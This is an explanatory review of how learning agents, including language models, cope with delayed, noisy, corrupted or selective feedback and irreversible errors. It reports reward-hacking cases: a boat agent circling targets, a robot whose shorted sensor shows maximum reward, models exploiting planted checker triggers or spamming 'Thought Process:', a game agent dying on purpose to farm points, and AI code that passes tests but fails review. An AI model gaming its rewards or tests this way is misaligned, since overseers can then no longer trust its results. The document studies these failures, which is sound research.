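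The results varied greatly between identical games. Over 30 games, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 and its worst was 8,644. Small differences in early orders changed the stock levels that later decisions depended on, so the variation grew over time and up the supply chain. With Qwen-3 4B, the researchers tried taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order. This didn't help, because the model tended to overreact to shortages and neglect beer already on its way, and a majority vote can't remove errors that most of the answers share.

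Long and colleagues did lower Qwen-3 4B's costs by training it on simulated games with varying demand. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. They avoided learned value estimates, which they considered unreliable when costs come late and each agent sees only part of the chain. The best of the four ways they tried to assign credit judged each order by that agent's own costs from that week to the end of the game, leaving out costs that came before the order.

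Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested newer models in November without any training for the game. In their version, an importer replaces the distributor, players order daily, and demand varies at random between zero and eight. The table compares the models' costs with those of a simple rule that orders enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to a fixed total. It also shows how much weight each model gave to goods on the way relative to goods in stock.

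| Who places the orders | Cost above the simple rule | Weight on goods on the way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 27% or less |
| A rule fitted to Sterman's players | 116% | 34% |

All four models did better than the rule fitted to people, and Terra did almost as well as the simple rule in its first games. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

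Joo and colleagues then added a typhoon warning, which gave a 50% chance that the importer's port would close six days later. Deliveries took four days, so the importer had two days to order goods that could arrive in time. A small extra order by the importer alone lowered the expected cost slightly. But three of the four models ordered about two to four times the extra stock called for by a rule that covered the expected shortage, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too. The warning clearly raised costs for Opus and Sonnet, but the increase for Terra and Sol was small enough to be due to chance.

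Sonnet lost the most, partly because it kept ordering extra while the port was closed and nothing could arrive. Every agent's instructions included how long deliveries took and how demand varied. A newcomer to a real supply chain might have to learn these things from late deliveries and lost sales.

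## Noisy and misleading feedback

A late result is still useful if it is right, but results can also be wrong. Noise slows an agent down, while bias can make it increasingly sure of a wrong answer.

### How much time noise costs

Suppose the shopkeeper has two ways of greeting people who come in. After one greeting 50% of them buy something, and after the other 55% do. If she can learn this only by counting, the number of customers she needs for each greeting is roughly

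n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / gap² ≈ 3.92 / gap²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no result when both answers are about equally likely. With a gap of 0.05, she needs about 1,570 customers for each greeting, which takes a month at 100 customers a day.

Suppose her assistant keeps the tally and, at random, writes down a quarter of the results the wrong way round. The 50% greeting still shows 50%, but the 55% greeting shows 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 45%, or 52.5%. The gap has halved, so she needs four times as many customers, and the comparison takes four months instead of one. If the assistant gets 40% of the results wrong, the gap shrinks to one point and the comparison takes more than two years, and at 50% the tally contains no information.

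Better reasoning can help her choose what to test, though it can't recover information lost in the tally. She can detect a difference of 20 points with only about 100 customers per greeting. A capable newcomer can therefore improve quickly by starting with changes that are likely to matter a lot, but she will need much longer to find the small refinements that the previous owner found over twenty years.

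### Corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies feedback that is wrong in the same way every time. It distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot steps into the shower, its reward sensor short-circuits, and the robot observes the maximum reward. In a real example, a program learned to steer a racing boat in circles through the same few targets, scoring highly but losing every race.

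The robot might suspect that the shower reading is false and go back to cleaning. But perhaps the shower reading is right and the cleaning readings are false. Each place gives the same reading on every visit, so repeat visits add no information.

The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and pairs each world with another in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and sensor errors exactly hide the change. An agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both, and its average rewards in the two add up to 1. Therefore, if no sensor error can be ruled out, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

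Everitt and colleagues prove that assuming most reward readings are right may not be enough for an agent to do better, even in an easy setting with few false readings, no traps and plenty of good states. They compare an agent that takes its reward at face value with one that knows readings can be false and treats the reward only as evidence. In the worst case, both settle in the same bad state. With ten states whose readings might be false, each agent loses 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step, forever. The second agent reasons correctly, but its observations don't distinguish a false high reading from a good state.

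Learning becomes possible again if the agent can check a state from somewhere else, as when a person describes the shower to a robot standing in the hall. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn every true reward in a finite time if, for each state, one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a position that it knows to be reliable.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q positions, when at most q positions give false readings. With one unreliable position, three are enough, because the two correct readings outvote the false one.

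Both conditions require knowing something in advance, either which source to trust or how many can be wrong. The sources must also not share their errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable automatic checkers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges make such similar mistakes that their combined votes are worth about two independent ones. The shopkeeper's ratings at the till also share a bias, but a few dozen cards filled in at home might reveal it.

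An agent without such a check can still limit the damage. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the many states that look good instead of going to the one that looks best, because the highest reading is often false. This works if good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones.

### Results that only some choices reveal

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, just as a personnel manager never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

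*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which more data cannot show which of two prediction rules is better. In terms of loans, a lender knows the outcome for a quarter of its applicants, half of whom repaid. One rule predicts that everyone repays and the other that nobody does, so each is wrong for half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first rule is wrong for 12.5% of all applicants and the second for 87.5%. If none would have repaid, the error rates are reversed. The lender's records are the same in both cases, even if it has a million of them.

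Retraining on such records can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker that accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Each time it retrains on those results, its model moves to the most extreme setting allowed, because nothing it observes counts against that setting.

Selective feedback can also turn noise into bias. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time and so never correct a mistaken impression. If the shopkeeper tries a new baker whose bread is stale one day in ten, and the first delivery happens to be stale, she may never order again and so will always underrate that baker. If the first delivery had been unusually good, she would have kept ordering and soon learned the baker's usual quality. Her errors start out random,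 but only the favourable ones get corrected. An optimistic agent avoids this bias because it goes back to options it has rarely tried.

A lender can also explore, though doing so costs money. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that one lending platform approved every application for three weeks, which revealed how applicants it would normally have rejected repaid their loans. Looking up a few carefully chosen outcomes may be cheaper. In Mansouri's experiments with loans whose outcomes were known but hidden, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty caused by the missing data, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

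The remaining option is to assume something about the missing cases. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), lenders often fill in the missing outcomes by extrapolating from the loans they granted, which is called "reject inference". Mansouri's method makes a weaker assumption, that the odds of repayment differ by at most a chosen factor between similar people with known and unknown outcomes. If that factor is two and half of the known group repaid, between a third and two thirds of the unknown group would have repaid. The lender has to use outside knowledge to choose the factor, because it can't be estimated from the lender's own records.

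### Training models with unreliable checkers

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming with a *verifier*, an automatic checker that passes or fails each answer. Verifiers make many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that four settings of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of correct answers written in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Programming tests tend instead to pass programs that contain bugs.

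Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measured what random mistakes do. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped some of the verdicts. Their theory predicts that the outcome depends on

J = share of correct answers passed − share of wrong answers passed

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. If a checker rejects a quarter of the correct answers and accepts a quarter of the wrong ones, J falls to 0.5, the same halving as in the shopkeeper's tally. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

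| Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was clearly above zero, but training nearly destroyed its ability when J was slightly below zero. In the theory, as long as J is positive, its size affects only how fast the model learns, so a model trained with a poor checker eventually catches up. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 updates.

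Other models vary in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test after training with the verdicts on 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% after training with clean verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Mistakes that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted such mistakes in the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. When the checker passed wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it passed wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Neither the overall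 error rate nor J predicted these differences well.

This also happens with mistakes nobody planted. In one study in the survey, the judge was a language model that tended to approve anything that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

But a faulty checker doesn't always teach the model bad behavior. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used ordinary programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. Nearly half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs, yet such programs did not become more common during training. The faults in the tests were presumably too scattered for the model to find a trick that worked across many problems.

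The damage therefore depends on whether the model can find an error in the reward and repeatedly exploit it, and a more capable model is better able to do both. Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to produce the output that triggers the error cannot exploit it. A capable model might recognise that a reward is mistaken, but training would still strengthen whatever behaviour had earned it. Nearly all this evidence comes from small models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a model from the Qwen family.

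A trusted second source of feedback helps, as it does in the theory of corrupted reward. Using a correct checker at every tenth step of the arithmetic experiment reduced the stalls to delays. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models have improved even when the rewards were random. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something already in the model or the training method.

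Memorisation may explain part of the gains. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorised answers in the internal activity of Qwen models, but not in Llama or OLMo.

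Memory can't explain everything, because random rewards have since helped other models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of meaningless text. When the text came after an instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The researchers think the instruction drew out behaviour the model was already capable of, and some of the random updates happened to make that behaviour more usable. Another possible explanation is that *clipping*, which limits how far each update can change the model, favours habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

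Researchers have not settled how much each explanation contributes. In every explanation, the model improves by changing how it uses what it already had. A newcomer can likewise improve in its first weeks by settling into habits it brought along, without learning anything from the setting's feedback.

### What the tests don't measure

About half of the AI-written code that passes automatic tests would not satisfy the people responsible for the software, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter such a project, reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models. Most of the solutions had passed the tests, and the maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written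 them.

Maintainers' verdicts are noisy too. METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. To correct for this, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. Some of the models' solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

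The tests' errors were mostly in accepting bad solutions. METR had maintainers review solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a good solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also be too strict, because developers often write them to check one particular fix rather than every valid one.

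The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also stresses that the models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. So the study doesn't show that the models couldn't satisfy maintainers, or that systems which improved only against tests must fail outside them. But a model can't learn to write readable code from a test that ignores readability, however often it runs the test, while it could learn this from a few of a maintainer's comments.

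### When people can trust their intuition

Research on human experts reached similar conclusions much earlier. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, started from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition:

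- The environment must contain *valid cues*, observable signs with a stable relation to what happens next.
- The person must have had a real chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had an infection before the blood test showed it, using signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. People who pick individual shares don't meet the first condition, because the price would already reflect any public sign of a coming rise. A cue can be valid without being certain. Poker involves a lot of chance, for example, but good players still learn which bets are favourable.

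People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is sparse and weak. Experts can also be skilled at only part of their job. A financial analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones, but may feel equally confident about both.

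Hogarth and colleagues call an environment *kind* if the information people learn from matches what they later have to judge, apart from random differences, and *wicked* if the two differ systematically. A very noisy environment can therefore be kind, even though predictions in it may be less accurate than in some wicked ones.

Their example of a wicked environment is an early 20th-century New York doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would get typhoid. He felt their tongues before making each prediction, and he was always right because his unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. He got plenty of feedback, and all of it confirmed his predictions. To find the mistake, he would have needed patients he hadn't touched, or enough knowledge of how typhoid spreads to suspect his own hands.

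Any learner needs valid cues, since nobody can predict an outcome from signs unrelated to it. Any learner also needs feedback that matches the question, or some independent check on that feedback, because the proofs about corrupted reward hold however well the agent reasons. Noise also sets a minimum amount of experience for everyone, although how much more practice a person needs varies from person to person.

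People need prompt feedback partly because they forget what they saw and why they decided as they did. A program with complete records can match a result to a decision made two years earlier. But it still has to act without the result while it waits, unless early signs can stand in for it, and it may still have trouble telling which decision caused the result.

People, including experts, also overlook weak cues and apply them inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts, mostly in psychology and medicine, with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. In another study, 29 clinicians judged the same 861 patients from a personality test. A simple formula fitted to each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Each formula used the same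 cues as the clinician but weighed them the same way every time.

Kahneman and Klein recommend leaving decisions about personal loans to algorithms, since defaults are rare and the warning signs are weak. An algorithm avoids the inconsistency of loan officers, but if it learns only from the loans they granted, it also lacks feedback on the applicants they rejected.

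## Errors that cannot be undone

A lender that makes a bad loan loses some money, learns from the loss and lends to the next applicant. Most of the results so far assume that an agent can keep acting and learning like this after a mistake. If some mistakes are irreversible, the agent may have to get an action right before getting any feedback on it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two possible worlds, each with two actions, a and b. In the first world, a gives a reward of 1 every time, while b leads to a trap where the agent gets 0 forever, whatever it does. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it picks b with probability p, its chance of entering the trap is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so in one of them the chance is at least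 50%, however capable the agent is.

Real choices are seldom this symmetrical. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that chemists avoid exposure to certain chemicals that have never harmed anyone, because they understand what similar chemicals do. So a capable agent can avoid some traps by reasoning, if it already knows enough about how they work.

Standard guarantees don't cover traps. Most are for *sublinear regret*, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million meets this standard. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but it never stops making mistakes, which is acceptable only if no single mistake does too much harm.

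Theorists usually ensure this by assuming that the world has no traps, or that it resets after each attempt, as a game does. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still have done from the state it had reached. By that measure, an agent in a trap performs perfectly, since no policy could do better there. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to meet such standards in general settings eventually enter every trap they encounter.

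### How small risks add up

An agent with a 0.1% chance of ruin at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps (0.999^1000) and a below 1% chance of surviving 5,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it would have to reduce the risk to about 0.001% per step.

An agent's risk of an irreversible error can fall at every step and still be too high. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/(t + 100), which starts at about 1% and falls as the agent learns. The chance of surviving T steps is then 100/(T + 100). By step 900 the risk is 0.1%, but the agent has only a 10% chance of surviving that long. By step 9,900 the risk is 0.01% and the chance of survival is 1%. Over time, the chance of survival goes to zero even though the average risk per step does too. To be safe, an agent has to keep the total risk over all its steps small.

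### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent with this aim. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of its payoffs:

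μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps minus the agent's. If the mentor would have a 99% chance and the agent has a 90% chance, the regret is 0.09. Plaut and colleagues require *subconstant regret*, meaning that this total gap must shrink towards zero as the planned number of steps grows. An agent that plans for a million steps must therefore be more careful at each step than one that plans for a thousand. The agent must also ask for help on a shrinking share of its steps.

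The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has to apply them beyond the cases it asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Formally, if the agent uses the mentor's answer from one situation in another, the risk rises by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. If L is 1 and the distance is 0.01, the risk rises by at most one percentage point.

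The paper's first theorem shows that, even with local generalization, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of its steps can face a world in which its regret approaches 1. In that world, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. It has no answer for at least 90% of the sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about 450,000 times. If L is 1 and the situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each mistake has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then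 about 1 in 77,000.

The second theorem is positive. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which regret and how often it asks the mentor both go to zero, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes. "Refuse any order above a certain size" is such a family, because the agent has only one number to find, whereas the mentor in the negative example followed 10,000 unrelated rules. For some families, including the one about order sizes, the situations must also be spread out enough that an opponent can't keep picking borderline cases.

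The algorithm asks the mentor at random moments to find out which policies in the family match the mentor's, so its mistakes become rare. It also asks whenever it is considering an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar situation. Any remaining mistakes therefore occur in situations similar to ones where the mentor took the same action, and they carry little extra risk. However, the guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is careless.

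### When actions change the situation

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it is compared with what the mentor would have done in the same situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which actions lead to new situations and the agent also wants a high reward. It compares the agent's whole path with the path the mentor would have taken from the same start. If the agent falls into a trap on its first step and the mentor would not have, the agent's regret includes everything it loses afterwards.

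Under similar conditions, they prove that the agent's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks a question both go to zero, without any resets. The main idea is that an error can lose the agent at most 1 for each remaining step, so at most about T over T steps. If the total chance of a harmful departure from the mentor's path is R, the expected loss is at most about R × T, or R per step. If R shrinks to zero as T grows, so does the average loss.

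But self-sufficiency can take extremely long. The limit on the number of questions grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, but about 530,000 if n is 10. With ten dimensions, the limit doesn't fall to one question in ten steps until T reaches 10^22. Plaut and colleagues think that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably, since their agent begins with no prior knowledge. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do.

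In Kosoy's earlier result, the agent can do better than its adviser, provided the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. Otherwise it lets the adviser act. Suppose an adviser picks at random among 20 safe routes. The agent can learn which is fastest and take it every time, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do about as well as its mentor.

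Kosoy's agent also needs relatively little help over a long run, delegating only about ten times as often when it plans 10,000 times further ahead. But the proof requires a finite number of situations, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true, so the guarantee doesn't cover a newcomer who hasn't considered the way the setting really works.

### An agent that tries everything

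An agent designed to find the best policy in every possible world can't avoid traps indefinitely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that eventually act as well as possible from their current situation, in any environment a computer could simulate. They prove that if the real environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They count the second outcome as a serious loss of ability, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself.

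To see why, suppose the agent has tried something dangerous 50 times and never tries it again. Some possible world has looked the same so far but would give the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent's guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will.

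The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and a sensible agent can avoid it by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always yields a reward of 0.5, while another yields nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. At first, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never yield a reward. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, it should be about 99% sure that the action never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying again would then sacrifice about ten times as much reward as the agent could expect to gain, so it stops trying. It might miss a large reward, but accepting that risk is often reasonable for the sake of safety.

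### Estimating the risk of rare disasters

An agent also needs to know how large a risk is before it can decide whether to take it, and rare disasters provide very little data. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p, we set this chance to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

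p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can put the risk below about 3%, but the record alone doesn't justify a lower figure. If the true risk were 2%, 13% of surgeons would have no deaths in their first 100 operations.

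Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, but that is their total distance, whether or not anyone died.

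Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. They would have to be about 13 times as safe to have an 80% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that we would need to see about 96 deaths to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

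In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly because it assumes such a small fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. More cars save time, but people still have to travel the same number of miles at an unknown risk. A newcomer with only one shop also can't run 1,000 shops at once to learn faster.

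Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher whose message Jones was answering, makes a more important qualification. The RAND calculation treats miles driven as the only evidence of safety and assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. But how confident we can be after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident we were before it. Strigini's example is airliners, whose manufacturers may claim a risk of less than one accident in a billion flying hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without an accident, or over 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Test flights therefore add almost no support for such a claim, and Strigini and a colleague argued in 1993 that the other evidence wasn't strong enough to support it either.

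*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) explains that prior knowledge matters most when nothing has gone wrong yet. If a surgeon has performed 100 operations without a death, her record alone gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk. If she also knows that 1,000 similar operations elsewhere led to one death, she can combine the two records and estimate a risk of 1 in 1,100. But this estimate is reliable only if the other operations are similar to hers, and her own results are too few to confirm that.

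### How people learn in dangerous fields

Surgeons and pilots learn to avoid disasters they have never caused. They learn from near misses, staged trials and advice, and they start with steps they can reverse.

Near misses and minor accidents are useful because they are much more common than disasters. For every 1.09 deaths, American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. By the same formula, a fleet would need about 3.9 million miles without an injury to match the human injury rate, and about 1.6 million without a crash to match the human crash rate. A hundred cars could drive these distances in about nine and four weeks, respectively. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study that could compare crash rates after only about 50 million miles.

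However, fewer crashes mean proportionally fewer deaths only if the ratio between them stays the same. A car that almost never bumps into anything but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at night would have a reassuring crash record. The early signs in a surrogate index have the same weakness. A near miss also helps only if someone notices it, because it appears as a success in a record of final outcomes. Some traps, like the one in Kosoy's two worlds, give no warning.

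Staged trials limit the harm done before the results are in. *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017) compares driverless cars with teenagers, who need practice on real roads to become safe and put other people at risk while they get it. Learner's permits restrict when and how teenagers can drive. Kalra suggested that US regulators start with low-risk pilot projects and allow more driverless cars only after a smaller number had proved safe.

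Such trials reduce uncertainty slowly. By the 3/n rule, if nobody dies among 30 patients who take a new drug, the upper bound on the risk of death is about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 patients without a death, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If the drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is still a 74% chance that it will kill nobody in a trial of 3,000. If the harm takes five years to appear, each stage has to last at least that long to detect it. Staged trials also miss harms that occur only at full scale.

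These trials work because the people running them survive the failures. A death is irreversible for the patient, but the doctors can learn from it and change the treatment. The shopkeeper can't use the loss of her largest customer this way, because she has only one such customer.

The shopkeeper can start with a step she can take back. One method of safe exploration that Cohen and colleagues list is to take only actions that will probably allow the agent to return to where it was. The shopkeeper could slightly raise the price of one delivery and see how the hotel manager reacts, instead of telling the hotel that all prices will rise by a third. But small changes usually have small effects, which take far more observations to detect, as with the two greetings.

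This approach fails when the danger rises suddenly. The hotel's manager might accept nine small increases without comment and sign with a rival after the tenth. Some actions, such as launching a rocket, have no small or reversible version. The agent also has to know which steps it can take back, and a newcomer may be wrong about that. In some trades, for example, a quoted price is binding.

Advice can warn an agent about a danger before it gets close, but giving it can take a lot of the adviser's time. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a program learn the Atari game Pong and block its paddle from going near the bottom of the screen, which they had declared a catastrophe. A network then learned to copy the person's decisions and took over. The time the person needed was

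seconds per screen × screens per dangerous attempt × dangerous attempts needed

or 0.8 × 166 × 120, which is about four and a half hours. The program went on to learn the game without a single catastrophe. If it had already been careful at the start and made a dangerous attempt only once in 100,000 screens, the person would have had to watch for about 110 days to see enough examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

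In the game Road Runner, the same method reduced deaths by a factor of 50 but didn't eliminate them. With an earlier version of the network, the program found a new way to die in a corner of the screen, which let it repeat an easy level for extra points. Penalties alone didn't stop the errors in any of the three games. In Pong, this was because the program kept forgetting how bad the errors were and had to make them again. The experiments also covered only catastrophes that the person could prevent at the last moment. Other mistakes become fatal hundreds of screens later, and spotting them in time takes skill.

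A current language model could learn the rule in Pong from one sentence, so the hours of watching were due to how that program learned. But many dangers are harder to put into words, and the adviser may not know about them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may have avoided a dangerous series of actions only because it was complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. If the shop's previous owner kept the hotel as a customer for twenty years without ever raising the prices he charged it, he can't say how the manager would respond to an increase.

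## Learning to act in the physical world

An adviser can put some warnings into words, but few people can explain how tightly to grip a wet glass. People learn this by handling glasses, and a robot has to learn it from physical experience, either its own or someone else's.

Physical experience is scarce partly because it takes real time. With enough computers, a program can play months of an Atari game in a day. A robot that takes two and a half minutes to pack a phone into its box can pack at most 24 an hour, and a faster processor hardly changes that. Someone also has to unpack the box before the next attempt. An early program called QT-Opt learned to pick up objects by training on over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). At one grasp every 30 seconds, a single robot would need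 about 200 days of nonstop work to make that many.

Robots also break down. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day when 96 robots practised the same task. The researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 of them. Most faults began with computers or the network, but nine began with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors.

Brian Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text and notes that robots have no comparable public stock of data to learn from. People wrote that text for their own reasons, and AI companies could collect it from the internet. A robot needs recordings that pair what it sees with the commands sent to its motors, and hardly anyone made these before people wanted to train robots. Fu (2026) explains in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* that such recordings are also tied to particular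 hardware, so a recording from one arm may be of little use to an arm with different joints.

### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a leading model. This is plausible, since reading 15 trillion words at 250 words a minute would take 114,000 years without stopping. The largest set of remote-controlled robot recordings that he knew of covered about one year. At that rate of collection, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

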